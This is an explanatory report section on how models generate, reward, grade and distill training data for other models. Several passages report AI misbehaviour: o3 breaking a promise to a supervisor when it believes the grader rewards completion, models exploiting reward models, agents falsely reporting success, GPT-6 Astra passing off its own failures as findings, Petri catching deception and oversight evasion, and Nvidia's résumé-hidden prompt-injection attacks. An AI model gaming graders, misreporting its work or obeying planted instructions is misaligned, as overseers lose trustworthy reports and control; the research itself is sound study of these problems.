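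The idea, called delta learning, is that the contrast between two answers can be useful even when the better one isn't worth imitating. When Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 to copy more of Qwen3 32B's reasoning, Olmo 3 got worse. The same text became useful once they paired it with much weaker answers from a small model, because DPO could then push Olmo 3 away from the small model's mistakes.

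The team combined this rule with a model judge for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without lengthy reasoning. That dataset has 259,922 prompts. Ai2's first attempt to improve the older judging method, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models writing the answers, gained nothing. Nearly all the answers were good, so the pairs had too little contrast. Deliberately including weak answers fixed this:

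| Preference data for a 7-billion-parameter model | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Olmo 2's data | 55.5 |
| New judge and newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, always rejecting the worst answer | 57.4 |
| Large model against small model, no judge | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pairs together | 60.4 |

About 70% of the final 2.8-point gain comes from a single reasoning test, BigBench Hard, so the benefit of combining the two is less general than it looks from the average. The simple rule may also work less well for other models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) applied the same pair of Qwen3 models to a finished 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and gained 0.17 points on average, compared with 3.18 from a mixed preference set made for a small Olmo 2 model.

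Ettinger and colleagues describe no human labeling of these pairs, but people contributed before and after the pairs were made. A fifth of the prompts for Olmo 3 Think came from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the staff designed nine mixtures of prompts by hand, which worked better than random sampling. The staff also chose the final model, partly by reading its answers.

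### Human and machine shares

| Preference data | Date | Size | Labels from people | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | 318,127 comparisons | 43% | A model applying written principles |
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | 340,025 pairs | None | GPT-4 |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | 354,192 examples | None described | A model judge |
| Olmo 3 Think | November 2025 | 200,000 prompts | None described | The larger model always wins |
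| Olmo 3 Instruct | November 2025 | 259,922 prompts | None described | The same rule, and model judges |

Nvidia still uses human preferences, but indirectly, to train a model that judges answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a data mixture of HelpSteer3, for which people compared answers; votes from a public website where visitors choose between two chatbots; and synthetic safety data. Nvidia used this mixture and the HelpSteer3 method to train a large Qwen3 model as the judge. The judge reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each and ranks them. During reinforcement learning it compares every pair of answers to a prompt, so 16 answers would require 120 comparisons.

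The human share therefore depends on whether we count the labels that trained the judge or the judgments that trained the final model. In a single training step for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, programs and models graded about 8,192 answers. Seventeen such steps bring the number of graded answers above the total number of human comparisons Anthropic used in 2022. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published a comparable breakdown for their current models.

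### Answers that a program can check

Training on mathematics and code often needs no preference data. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and the result is the reward. Ai2's program for mathematics simplifies the model's answer and a reference answer, then gives 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For code, the reward depends on test cases. For instructions such as "use fewer than 200 words", short functions check each requirement.

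Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight attempts succeed, each counts as zero and the model learns nothing from them. Ai2 removes these groups of attempts and looks for problems of suitable difficulty.

Rewards of this kind cover 80% of the 104,869 prompts in Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement-learning set. The other 20% are general chat prompts, for which a model judge scores the response, sometimes against a reference answer.

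Even when an answer can be checked automatically, the check can depend on a model's work. For several of the coding datasets, Ai2 had a model rewrite each problem, solve it and write the tests. Ai2 kept the problems where the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted any tests the solution failed. This removes many bad problems, but if the model misunderstood a problem, its solution and its tests may be wrong in the same way.

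Agents can also find the answer without solving the problem. Nvidia trains models on software bugs that people have already fixed, so the fix may be in the project's history. To prevent cheating, its engineers delete all later versions from the agent's copy and block downloads from GitHub.

### Rubrics written by models

Most professional questions have no single correct answer, but developers can break a good answer into points that are easier to check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a model write a weighted list of criteria from a question and a reference answer, labeling each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A model then grades answers against the list.

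For a question about a medicine, the rubric might give 5 points for naming a dangerous interaction, 3 for explaining it and 1 for being brief. A short answer that names the interaction without explaining it would get 6 of the 9 points, or a reward of 0.67. A single overall score wouldn't show that the explanation was missing.

A model can write a plausible rubric that rewards the wrong things. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) addresses this by training the rubric-writing model on human choices between research reports. The model earns a reward when its rubric scores the preferred report higher. Another model also rates the rubric's quality, but only the human comparisons directly check it against what readers want.

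### Training environments built by machine

An agent that uses tools needs an environment to practice in, which is a simulated office or computer with tasks and a way to score the result. Models now build many of these environments too. *Nemotron 3 Super* lists 84,864 training examples for using a computer's command line, of which 68,924 (81%) are synthetic. The others adapt existing mathematics and coding data.

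For Olmo 3 Instruct, language models generated 200,000 complete exchanges, including the user's requests and the tools' replies. Ai2 also collected about 29,000 exchanges with real tools, which are harder to produce but have more realistic sequences of steps. In Nvidia's safety training, one model hides a malicious instruction in a document, such as a résumé, and rewrites it until a second model follows it. Nvidia keeps only the successful attacks and trains its new model to resist them, while a program checks whether the model used a forbidden tool.

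Training in artificial settings seems to help in other settings. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports that training with a simulated tool server raised the score on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, from 48 to 56. *QUEST* (2026) describes a research agent trained entirely on synthetic tasks. Four people ranked the agent's reports on 100 questions against those of other systems, without knowing which system wrote them. The agent's average rank was 2.29, behind OpenAI's at 1.83 and Google's at 2.09 but far ahead of Alibaba's open Tongyi agent at 3.79.

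### Bias and length

A model trained on another model's judgments can learn that model's faults as well as its standards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the habit of agreeing with users can spread through preference pairs on neutral subjects. The datasets tested included Olmo 3's preference data. Checking the pairs for flattery may therefore not be enough to stop the habit from spreading. Model judges also tend to favor their own output.

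Length is easier to measure. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns to score longer answers about 0.5 higher, and a model in training can raise its score on every prompt by writing more.

Ai2 found that even its rule without a judge had this problem, because larger models write more. In a fifth of those pairs, the preferred answer was more than 564 tokens longer. For chat, the team therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores at first, but staff preferred the shorter answers, and the smaller model did better after reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes a different correction, which rewards the shorter answers in each group and penalizes the longer ones. This made answers 30% less verbose without reducing accuracy.

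Human raters have faults too, as the evasive answers at Anthropic showed. A developer can test a model judge thousands of times and correct its biases, but only those that somebody thinks to measure. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller than they were. Nvidia replaced it with a judge built from Ultra, which can also follow written principles. After each round of training, the team looked for new weaknesses and collected data to address them.

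### Models that learn to please the grader

A model might also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what they intended.

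The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The models then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

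| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The trend was weaker in some of the other tests, and these versions lacked the safety training that a released model gets. A separate experiment compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 33 points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86.

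Adding more varied training tasks may not remove the habit. A model that correctly guesses each grader's criteria gets full reward, so training has nothing to penalize. Replacing every automatic judge with a person wouldn't solve the problem, because a model could learn to please human graders too. But automatic grading probably makes the problem worse in practice, because it makes very long reinforcement-learning runs affordable.

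### What human experts still write

Developers now pay experts mostly to write difficult tasks and the criteria for judging responses. Nvidia worked with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, and used professional office tasks from the vendor AfterQuery.

Surge AI, another vendor, has measured what its own data adds. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained five versions of Nvidia's model, each on one set of tasks written by experts. Hidden tests graded the software tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol graded the other four sets. For two of those, the reward was

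(c + 0.5a) ÷ 1.5

where c is the share of the experts' criteria that the answer met, and a is 1 if it met all of them and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria gets 0.6 and one that meets all ten gets 1, so the last criterion is worth far more than the others.

Scores rose on all twelve main benchmarks, by 4.5 to 13.8 points, though one of the gains could be due to chance. Surge has an interest in this result and built four of the benchmarks. GPT-6.1 Sol also graded four of them, so part of those gains could come from learning what that model scores highly. But programs graded five others, including a test of office tasks, where the score rose from 14.8% to 27.5%.

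The experts' criteria also affected how the models worked. The version trained to use office tools had rubrics that listed things it must not change, and the share of office tasks in which it broke a rule fell from 37.3% to 32.5%. The version trained to answer questions about documents also completed more office tasks than before, but the share in which it broke a rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%.

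## Evaluation: models that write and grade the tests

Most of the decisions described so far, from where to set a filter's cut-off to which chat model to release, were based on test results. Testing a model means writing questions or tasks, running the model on them, and grading its output. For a multiple-choice exam such as MMLU, people write the questions and a program does the rest. Language models can now do all three, even for qualities such as honesty that have no answer key.

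### Model-written questions

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, used language models to write tests. For each trait, they prompted a model to write statements that someone with the trait would agree with and statements that such a person would reject. A second model discarded statements that didn't fit their label. The researchers then asked the target model whether it would say each statement, and a program counted the answers. They made 154 datasets with methods like this, and crowdworkers who checked samples agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

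One set of questions began with a short biography of the user that hinted at the user's opinions. On questions about philosophy and AI research, the largest models matched those opinions in more than 90% of their answers. This fault is now called sycophancy, and model-written tests exposed it in models from the laboratory that ran the tests.

Designing a whole benchmark is harder than writing questions. In August 2026 Berk Kalelioğlu, of the industry site AIMultiple, reported that he and his colleagues had asked 12 language models to devise a test, build it, try it on four other models and write up the scores. Each model made one attempt on database queries and one on tool use, and all 24 attempts fell short on at least one criterion. Most of the models could write a test but judged its difficulty poorly. With four more benchmark-designing models included, only six of 32 attempts passed a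 check on predictions. To pass, a model had to predict the best and worst performers on its own benchmark and get at least two of the four scores within its predicted ranges.

### Models as judges

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues made the best-known case for model graders in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). People wrote 80 two-part questions and six chatbots answered them. GPT-4 and human experts then compared the answers in pairs. The table shows how often they agreed on the first part of each question:

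| Votes counted | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Clear preferences only | 85% | 81% | 50% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, which helped to make model judges common. But it was less reliable on some kinds of questions. In 20 gradings of answers to mathematics questions, GPT-4 got 14 wrong, often on problems it could solve. Seeing a wrong answer seemed to mislead it. When researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and then gave it that solution for comparison, it got three gradings wrong.

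RAND, a research organization, tested five ways of having a model grade against a rubric. It warns that models' grades can differ from experts' grades, particularly in specialized scientific fields.

### Petri and Bloom

A list of questions can't show how a model behaves in the middle of a long job, when it might hide a mistake from its employer. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing this kind of behavior. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, called a seed instruction. An auditor model uses the description to write the target model's instructions, play the user, and make up the results of any tools the target calls. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as deception, and the researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

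By this report's definitions, these tests are machine-generated and machine-judged, while people choose what to look for and interpret the results. Anthropic first tried each of 111 seed instructions on 14 models and found cases of deception, attempts to escape oversight and cooperation with misuse. According to The Decoder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best overall. Some models also tried to report their employer for explicitly harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. They seemed to react more to the pattern of the story than to any harm in it, which a count of whistleblowing attempts would not have revealed.

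A model may also notice artificial details, suspect a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and several measures to make the scenes more realistic. For a new comparison of ten models, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges. The best results came from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were made by the same two companies as the auditors. They may be the best-behaved models, but the scores alone can't rule out favoritism.

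Petri 3.0, released later in 2026, has an add-on called Dish that runs the model being tested with the instructions and surrounding software of a real product. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company controls the tool. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation lists over 170 built-in seed instructions.

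Petri looks for many kinds of behavior at once. Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025 and later integrated with Petri, measures how often one chosen behavior occurs. A person describes the behavior and can add examples. One model works out what would count as an instance, and another invents scenarios likely to provoke the behavior. A third plays the user and simulates the tools, and a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10. Bloom reports the share of conversations that score at least 7. Anthropic published results for four behaviors in 16 models, with 100 scenarios per behavior and three repetitions, for a total of 19,200 conversations.

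To check the judge, Anthropic's researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was next with 0.75. This statistic compares two rankings. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items, then, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² ÷ (n · (n² − 1))

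Suppose people rank five transcripts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the ranks are off by one, so ρ is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8. A correlation of 0.86 means that the judge mostly gets the order right, with some neighbors swapped, but the scores themselves can still be wrong. A judge that scored every transcript two points too low would have a perfect correlation, yet a conversation that deserved an 8 would get a 6 and drop out of the reported share.

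Anthropic also ran Bloom on ten models, each of which it had deliberately given an odd habit. Bloom distinguished nine of them from an ordinary Claude model. The tenth model's habit was self-promotion, and people who read the transcripts found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. This test is better evidence than the correlation in one respect, because the researchers knew which models had the added habit.

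### Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead graded models' work by hand. Its staff chose tasks from their own jobs and held models to the standard they expect of a colleague. Anson Ho, a researcher there, had tried something similar in February 2026, and AI failed every task he set.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round of tests. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It worked without human help and got one attempt per task.

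The score is the share of a rubric's items that the work satisfies. A chart that meets eight of ten requirements scores 80%, but Epoch would still send it back. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the October leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work, since the remaining items may be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

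In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analyzed a data center about as well as a contractor. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

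The "none on any task" result partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Leaving out tasks that AI can already do makes it look less useful than it is in practice.

The 17-point gap between the two leaders is more surprising, because they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train their models for these benchmarks. Hand grading can pick up differences in judgment and taste that benchmarks miss.

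But the gap may also come from the choice of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design and finance, but calls it bad at software engineering. Epoch's tasks are few and come from one employer. Its study is strong evidence that these models can't yet replace Epoch's staff, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is the better worker in general.

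### Biased judges

Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second, is the easiest fault to measure. A researcher shows the judge two answers, swaps them and asks again. When Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and an early Claude model in 24%. Nearly all of Claude's inconsistent verdicts favored the first answer. In its comparison of human and AI feedback, Google asked in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels most of the effect but doubles the computation.

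Swapping does nothing about self-preference, because the judge's own answer is there in either order. Measuring it also takes more than counting how often a judge votes for itself, since a strong model's answers may deserve to win. One method uses people as the reference:

self-preference = (how often the judge picks its own answer) − (how often people pick that answer)

If a judge picks its own answers 70% of the time and people pick them 60% of the time, its self-preference is 10 points. Zheng and colleagues found about 10 points for GPT-4, 25 for Claude and none for GPT-3.5, but they had too little data to be sure.

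Models may favor their own writing partly because they recognize it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from other writers' 73.5% of the time. When they trained models to recognize their own writing better, the models also favored it more.

A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) helps explain this using tasks with known answers. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and were usually right to. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to choose them anyway. Having the judge reason at length before its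 verdict reduced this harmful preference.

Anthropic saw a similar effect when it used Bloom to measure self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4 became less biased with more reasoning, mainly because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry. A developer can also use a judge from another company. This works less well if the judge generated training data for one of the models being compared, because that model may have picked up the judge's style, a problem known as preference leakage. For example, a Qwen3 judge might favor Olmo 3, which was trained on a large amount of text generated by Qwen3.

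Errors that models share are harder to deal with. Researchers measure them by taking questions that two models both got wrong and counting how often the models gave the same wrong answer. If each question has four options and mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, two unrelated models would match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models on one leaderboard matched 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A panel of judges from several companies therefore offers less protection than its size suggests, although it should still dilute any one model's bias toward itself.

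### The circularity argument

Some of the systems described so far use models at nearly every stage of development, which invites the objection that AI is marking its own homework. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A model chooses or writes the text that a new model learns from.
2. A model supplies the reward that shapes the new model's behavior.
3. A model grades the result.
4. These models have some errors in common.
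5. Nothing outside this group of models checks for those errors.

If all five are true, a common error goes undetected. The filter keeps pages that contain it, the reward model gives high scores to answers that repeat it, and the grader marks those answers correct, so test scores can even rise as the error spreads.

Models that check the same statements can let through far more false ones when they share a blind spot. Suppose the filter, the reward model and the grader each miss 10% of false statements. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 1 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose half of each model's misses come from a blind spot common to all three. That blind spot alone lets through 5% of false statements, or 50 in 1,000. Adding a fourth model with the same blind spot would hardly change this, but an outside check that independently misses 10% would cut it to about 5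 in 1,000.

The first three premises are at least partly true of Claude, because Anthropic uses Claude's constitution both to create and to grade training data, and Claude models have served as auditors and judges in Petri. The first two also hold for parts of Olmo 3's training, where Qwen3 models created and graded training data. But Ai2 judged the finished model largely on benchmarks with known answers, and its staff read the model's replies themselves.

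The fourth premise is well supported but easy to overstate. GPT-4's errors in grading mathematics mostly disappeared when it first solved the problem itself, so a model can correct some of its own mistakes by approaching the question differently. Sycophancy is another counterexample. Models wrote the questions that exposed it, and nobody needed to know the right answers in philosophy to see that a model's answer changed with the user's biography. Researchers can also plant a fault, as in Bloom's ten altered models, so that they know exactly what the judge should find.

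The fifth premise fails wherever someone can compare a model's verdict with the facts. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives agents office tasks that involve several apps, then checks whether the right records have changed. In one analysis, Claude Opus reported success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. A grader that relied on these reports would have accepted most of the failures. Zapier sells automation software and built the benchmark itself, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

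Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, applied the same idea to research. They asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen, and used the human technique's measured gain as a fixed benchmark. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved at most 15% of that gain, but according to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise". The agents' own account of their success was unreliable, so the evaluation depended on the measured gain.

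Measurements can be flawed, as the kernels that exploited their tests showed, but people can find and fix a faulty test. The larger problem is that many important tasks have no such measurement. One response is to have experts decide in advance what counts as correct. *AI #172* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Dawn Song on Agents' Last Exam, for which more than 300 experts helped turn finished projects from 55 occupations into tasks that a program can grade. The experts' judgment is needed only once per task, and the program can then grade any number of models.

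That approach suits work with a definite result, such as a corrected spreadsheet. It suits research design much less well, because two good plans may have little in common. A model that mistakes its own faulty set-up for a discovery, as GPT-6 Astra did at Epoch, might well make the same mistake when grading another model's report. Laboratories increasingly want AI to do this kind of work, and some of the success rates they publish for it come from model graders. Until somebody finds a better check, the circularity argument is strongest for this work, and the remedy is to have people who know the job read it, as Epoch did, although this is slow.

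## Serving models: distillation and GPT-5.6's draft model

A laboratory pays once to train a model, then pays to run it for every answer. To produce a token, an ordinary language model needs about two calculations per parameter, and the chips have to read every parameter from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so chips that read 4 trillion bytes per second would need at least 35 milliseconds per token, compared with 3.5 milliseconds for a model a tenth of the size. Servers batch requests so that one reading of the parameters advances many users' answers at once, but a smaller model is still cheaper and faster.

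Companies therefore sell several sizes. By July 2026 OpenAI had 1 billion active users. In its GPT-5.6 family, Terra matched the older GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price, and Luna, the fastest, cost 80% less than the flagship, Sol. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT‑6 family* (2026) tells startups to match the model to the workload. The largest model may not be available to users at first. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it said Maverick had learned partly from Behemoth, a much larger model still in training.

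### Copying the teacher's probabilities

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its name in 2015. In the standard version, both models read the same passage, and training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Puzzle also used, with p now the teacher's probability for each token and q the student's:

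loss = Σ p · ln(p ÷ q)

Suppose only three words can follow "Tomorrow will be":

| Next word | Teacher | Student at first | Student later |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| rainy | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| windy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

At first the loss is 0.6 · ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) + 0.3 · ln(0.3 ÷ 0.4) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2), which is 0.243 − 0.086 − 0.069 = 0.088. Later it is about 0.005. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, so some developers keep only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position.

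Training on text that the teacher wrote is also called distillation, but it gives the student less information. If the teacher writes "sunny" or "rainy", the student trains on only that one word. It would need many similar sentences to learn that the teacher gives "rainy" half the probability of "sunny". But text is easy to get without access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models can divide it into tokens differently.

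In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at every position, so the corrections address mistakes the student actually makes. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use this form of distillation after pretraining.

### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

DeepSeek used the text version of distillation. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six smaller models trained to imitate it. Four were based on Alibaba's Qwen models and had 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other two were based on Meta's Llama models and had 8 and 70 billion.

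Models wrote most of the data used to train the students and judged some of it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the size of the training set as 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Mathematics made up 49% of the samples and code 26%. For about 600,000 samples, a partly trained version of R1 answered each question several times, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers. Programs could check many of these answers, and DeepSeek-V3 compared others with a reference. The remaining 200,000 or so samples covered tasks such as writing and translation, and some came from V3's own training data.

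DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It took the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model and ran over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science:

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

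Better reinforcement learning has since narrowed the gap. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a method, VAPO, that reached 60.4% on the AIME starting from the same base model. The highest score it lists for a model of this size, 79.7%, came from applying reinforcement learning after distillation, a step DeepSeek had deliberately left out.

Distillation may also need far fewer samples than DeepSeek used. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a model trained on 920 of R1's answers scored 61.2% on the 2024 AIME, while a model trained with reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems scored 50.6%. The 920 questions included past AIME problems, which may have helped the distilled model. The gap was wider on the 2025 AIME, at 50.0% to 32.9%.

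None of these comparisons includes the cost of training the teacher, R1, with reinforcement learning. A student's scores also usually stay below its teacher's. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Distilled models in service

Several developers say they distill the models they offer. Google used distillation for Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller models, according to its Gemini 2.5 report (2025). It also distilled every model in its open Gemma 3 family. Nvidia distilled the models it made with Puzzle. For Nemotron Nano 2 (2025), it cut a model from 12 billion parameters to 9 billion and used distillation to recover the lost quality.

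Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distilling the family's smaller models from its larger ones. It reports that, for the 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6% on the 2024 AIME, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point took 1,800 GPU-hours and reached 74.4%. OpenAI doesn't say in its post on GPT-5.6 how it made Terra and Luna.

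The shares of synthetic tokens that developers publish don't count the targets a teacher model produces in distillation. If a student model is trained only on web pages that people wrote, its corpus is 0% machine-generated, even when the teacher's probabilities are the target at every position.

### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits that nobody intended to pass on. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* later published. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out everything except properly formatted numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the lists and asked for its favorite animal. With GPT-4.1 nano, the share of answers naming the owl rose from 12% to about 60%. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction,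 showed no such change. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning, as did a tendency to give harmful answers.

The proposed explanation is that a model's preference for owls and the numbers it generates depend partly on the same weights. The preference slightly changes the numbers, and a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher did can match those numbers by changing in the same direction. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for small training steps. They found no reliable transfer when teacher and student started from different weights.

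Other researchers have reproduced the effect in some models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found it in Qwen and, more weakly, in Google's Gemma, but the French model Ministral showed almost no effect. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump named him in 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. For some animals, though, students named the animal less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favored it.

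*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training shortcut that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, whose size the researcher chooses. Transfer was strongest at intermediate sizes and disappeared when the team trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% when the test used no system prompt.

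Tang and colleagues disagree about LoRA, because they got transfer in a small model while training all its weights. They also tested the shared starting point more thoroughly than the original experiment had. In their main experiment with number lists, they counted a run as a success if the student preferred the chosen animal more than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in those runs |
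|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is usually small without one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after so much training that the students' general language ability suffered.

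A student model seems to pick up a teacher's traits more easily by copying its probabilities than by copying its text. When Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is partly because the teacher can give "bear" a higher probability even where the text never mentions one. Removing the names of ten animals from the loss sharply reduced the transfer, though some remained between copies of the same model.

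A small student can't start from the same weights as a much larger teacher, so the strongest form of the effect probably doesn't apply to most serving models. It could apply to a copy fine-tuned from the same model, or to a pruned model that inherits its parent's weights. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe agent habits, not just harmless traits like favorite animals, can pass to a student even after the training data is filtered. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) finds that a trait fades only slowly when each student teaches the next.

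Researchers are working on defenses. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes a training constraint that suppresses the transfer and preserves performance on the intended task. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that doesn't require developers to know the trait in advance, which they rarely would. Its experiments covered only one model, with 7 billion parameters.

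### Pruning and quantization

Developers can also shrink a trained model by pruning it, which means removing weights or whole components, usually the ones whose removal changes the model's output least. Further training then recovers some of the lost performance. Puzzle is an elaborate form of pruning.

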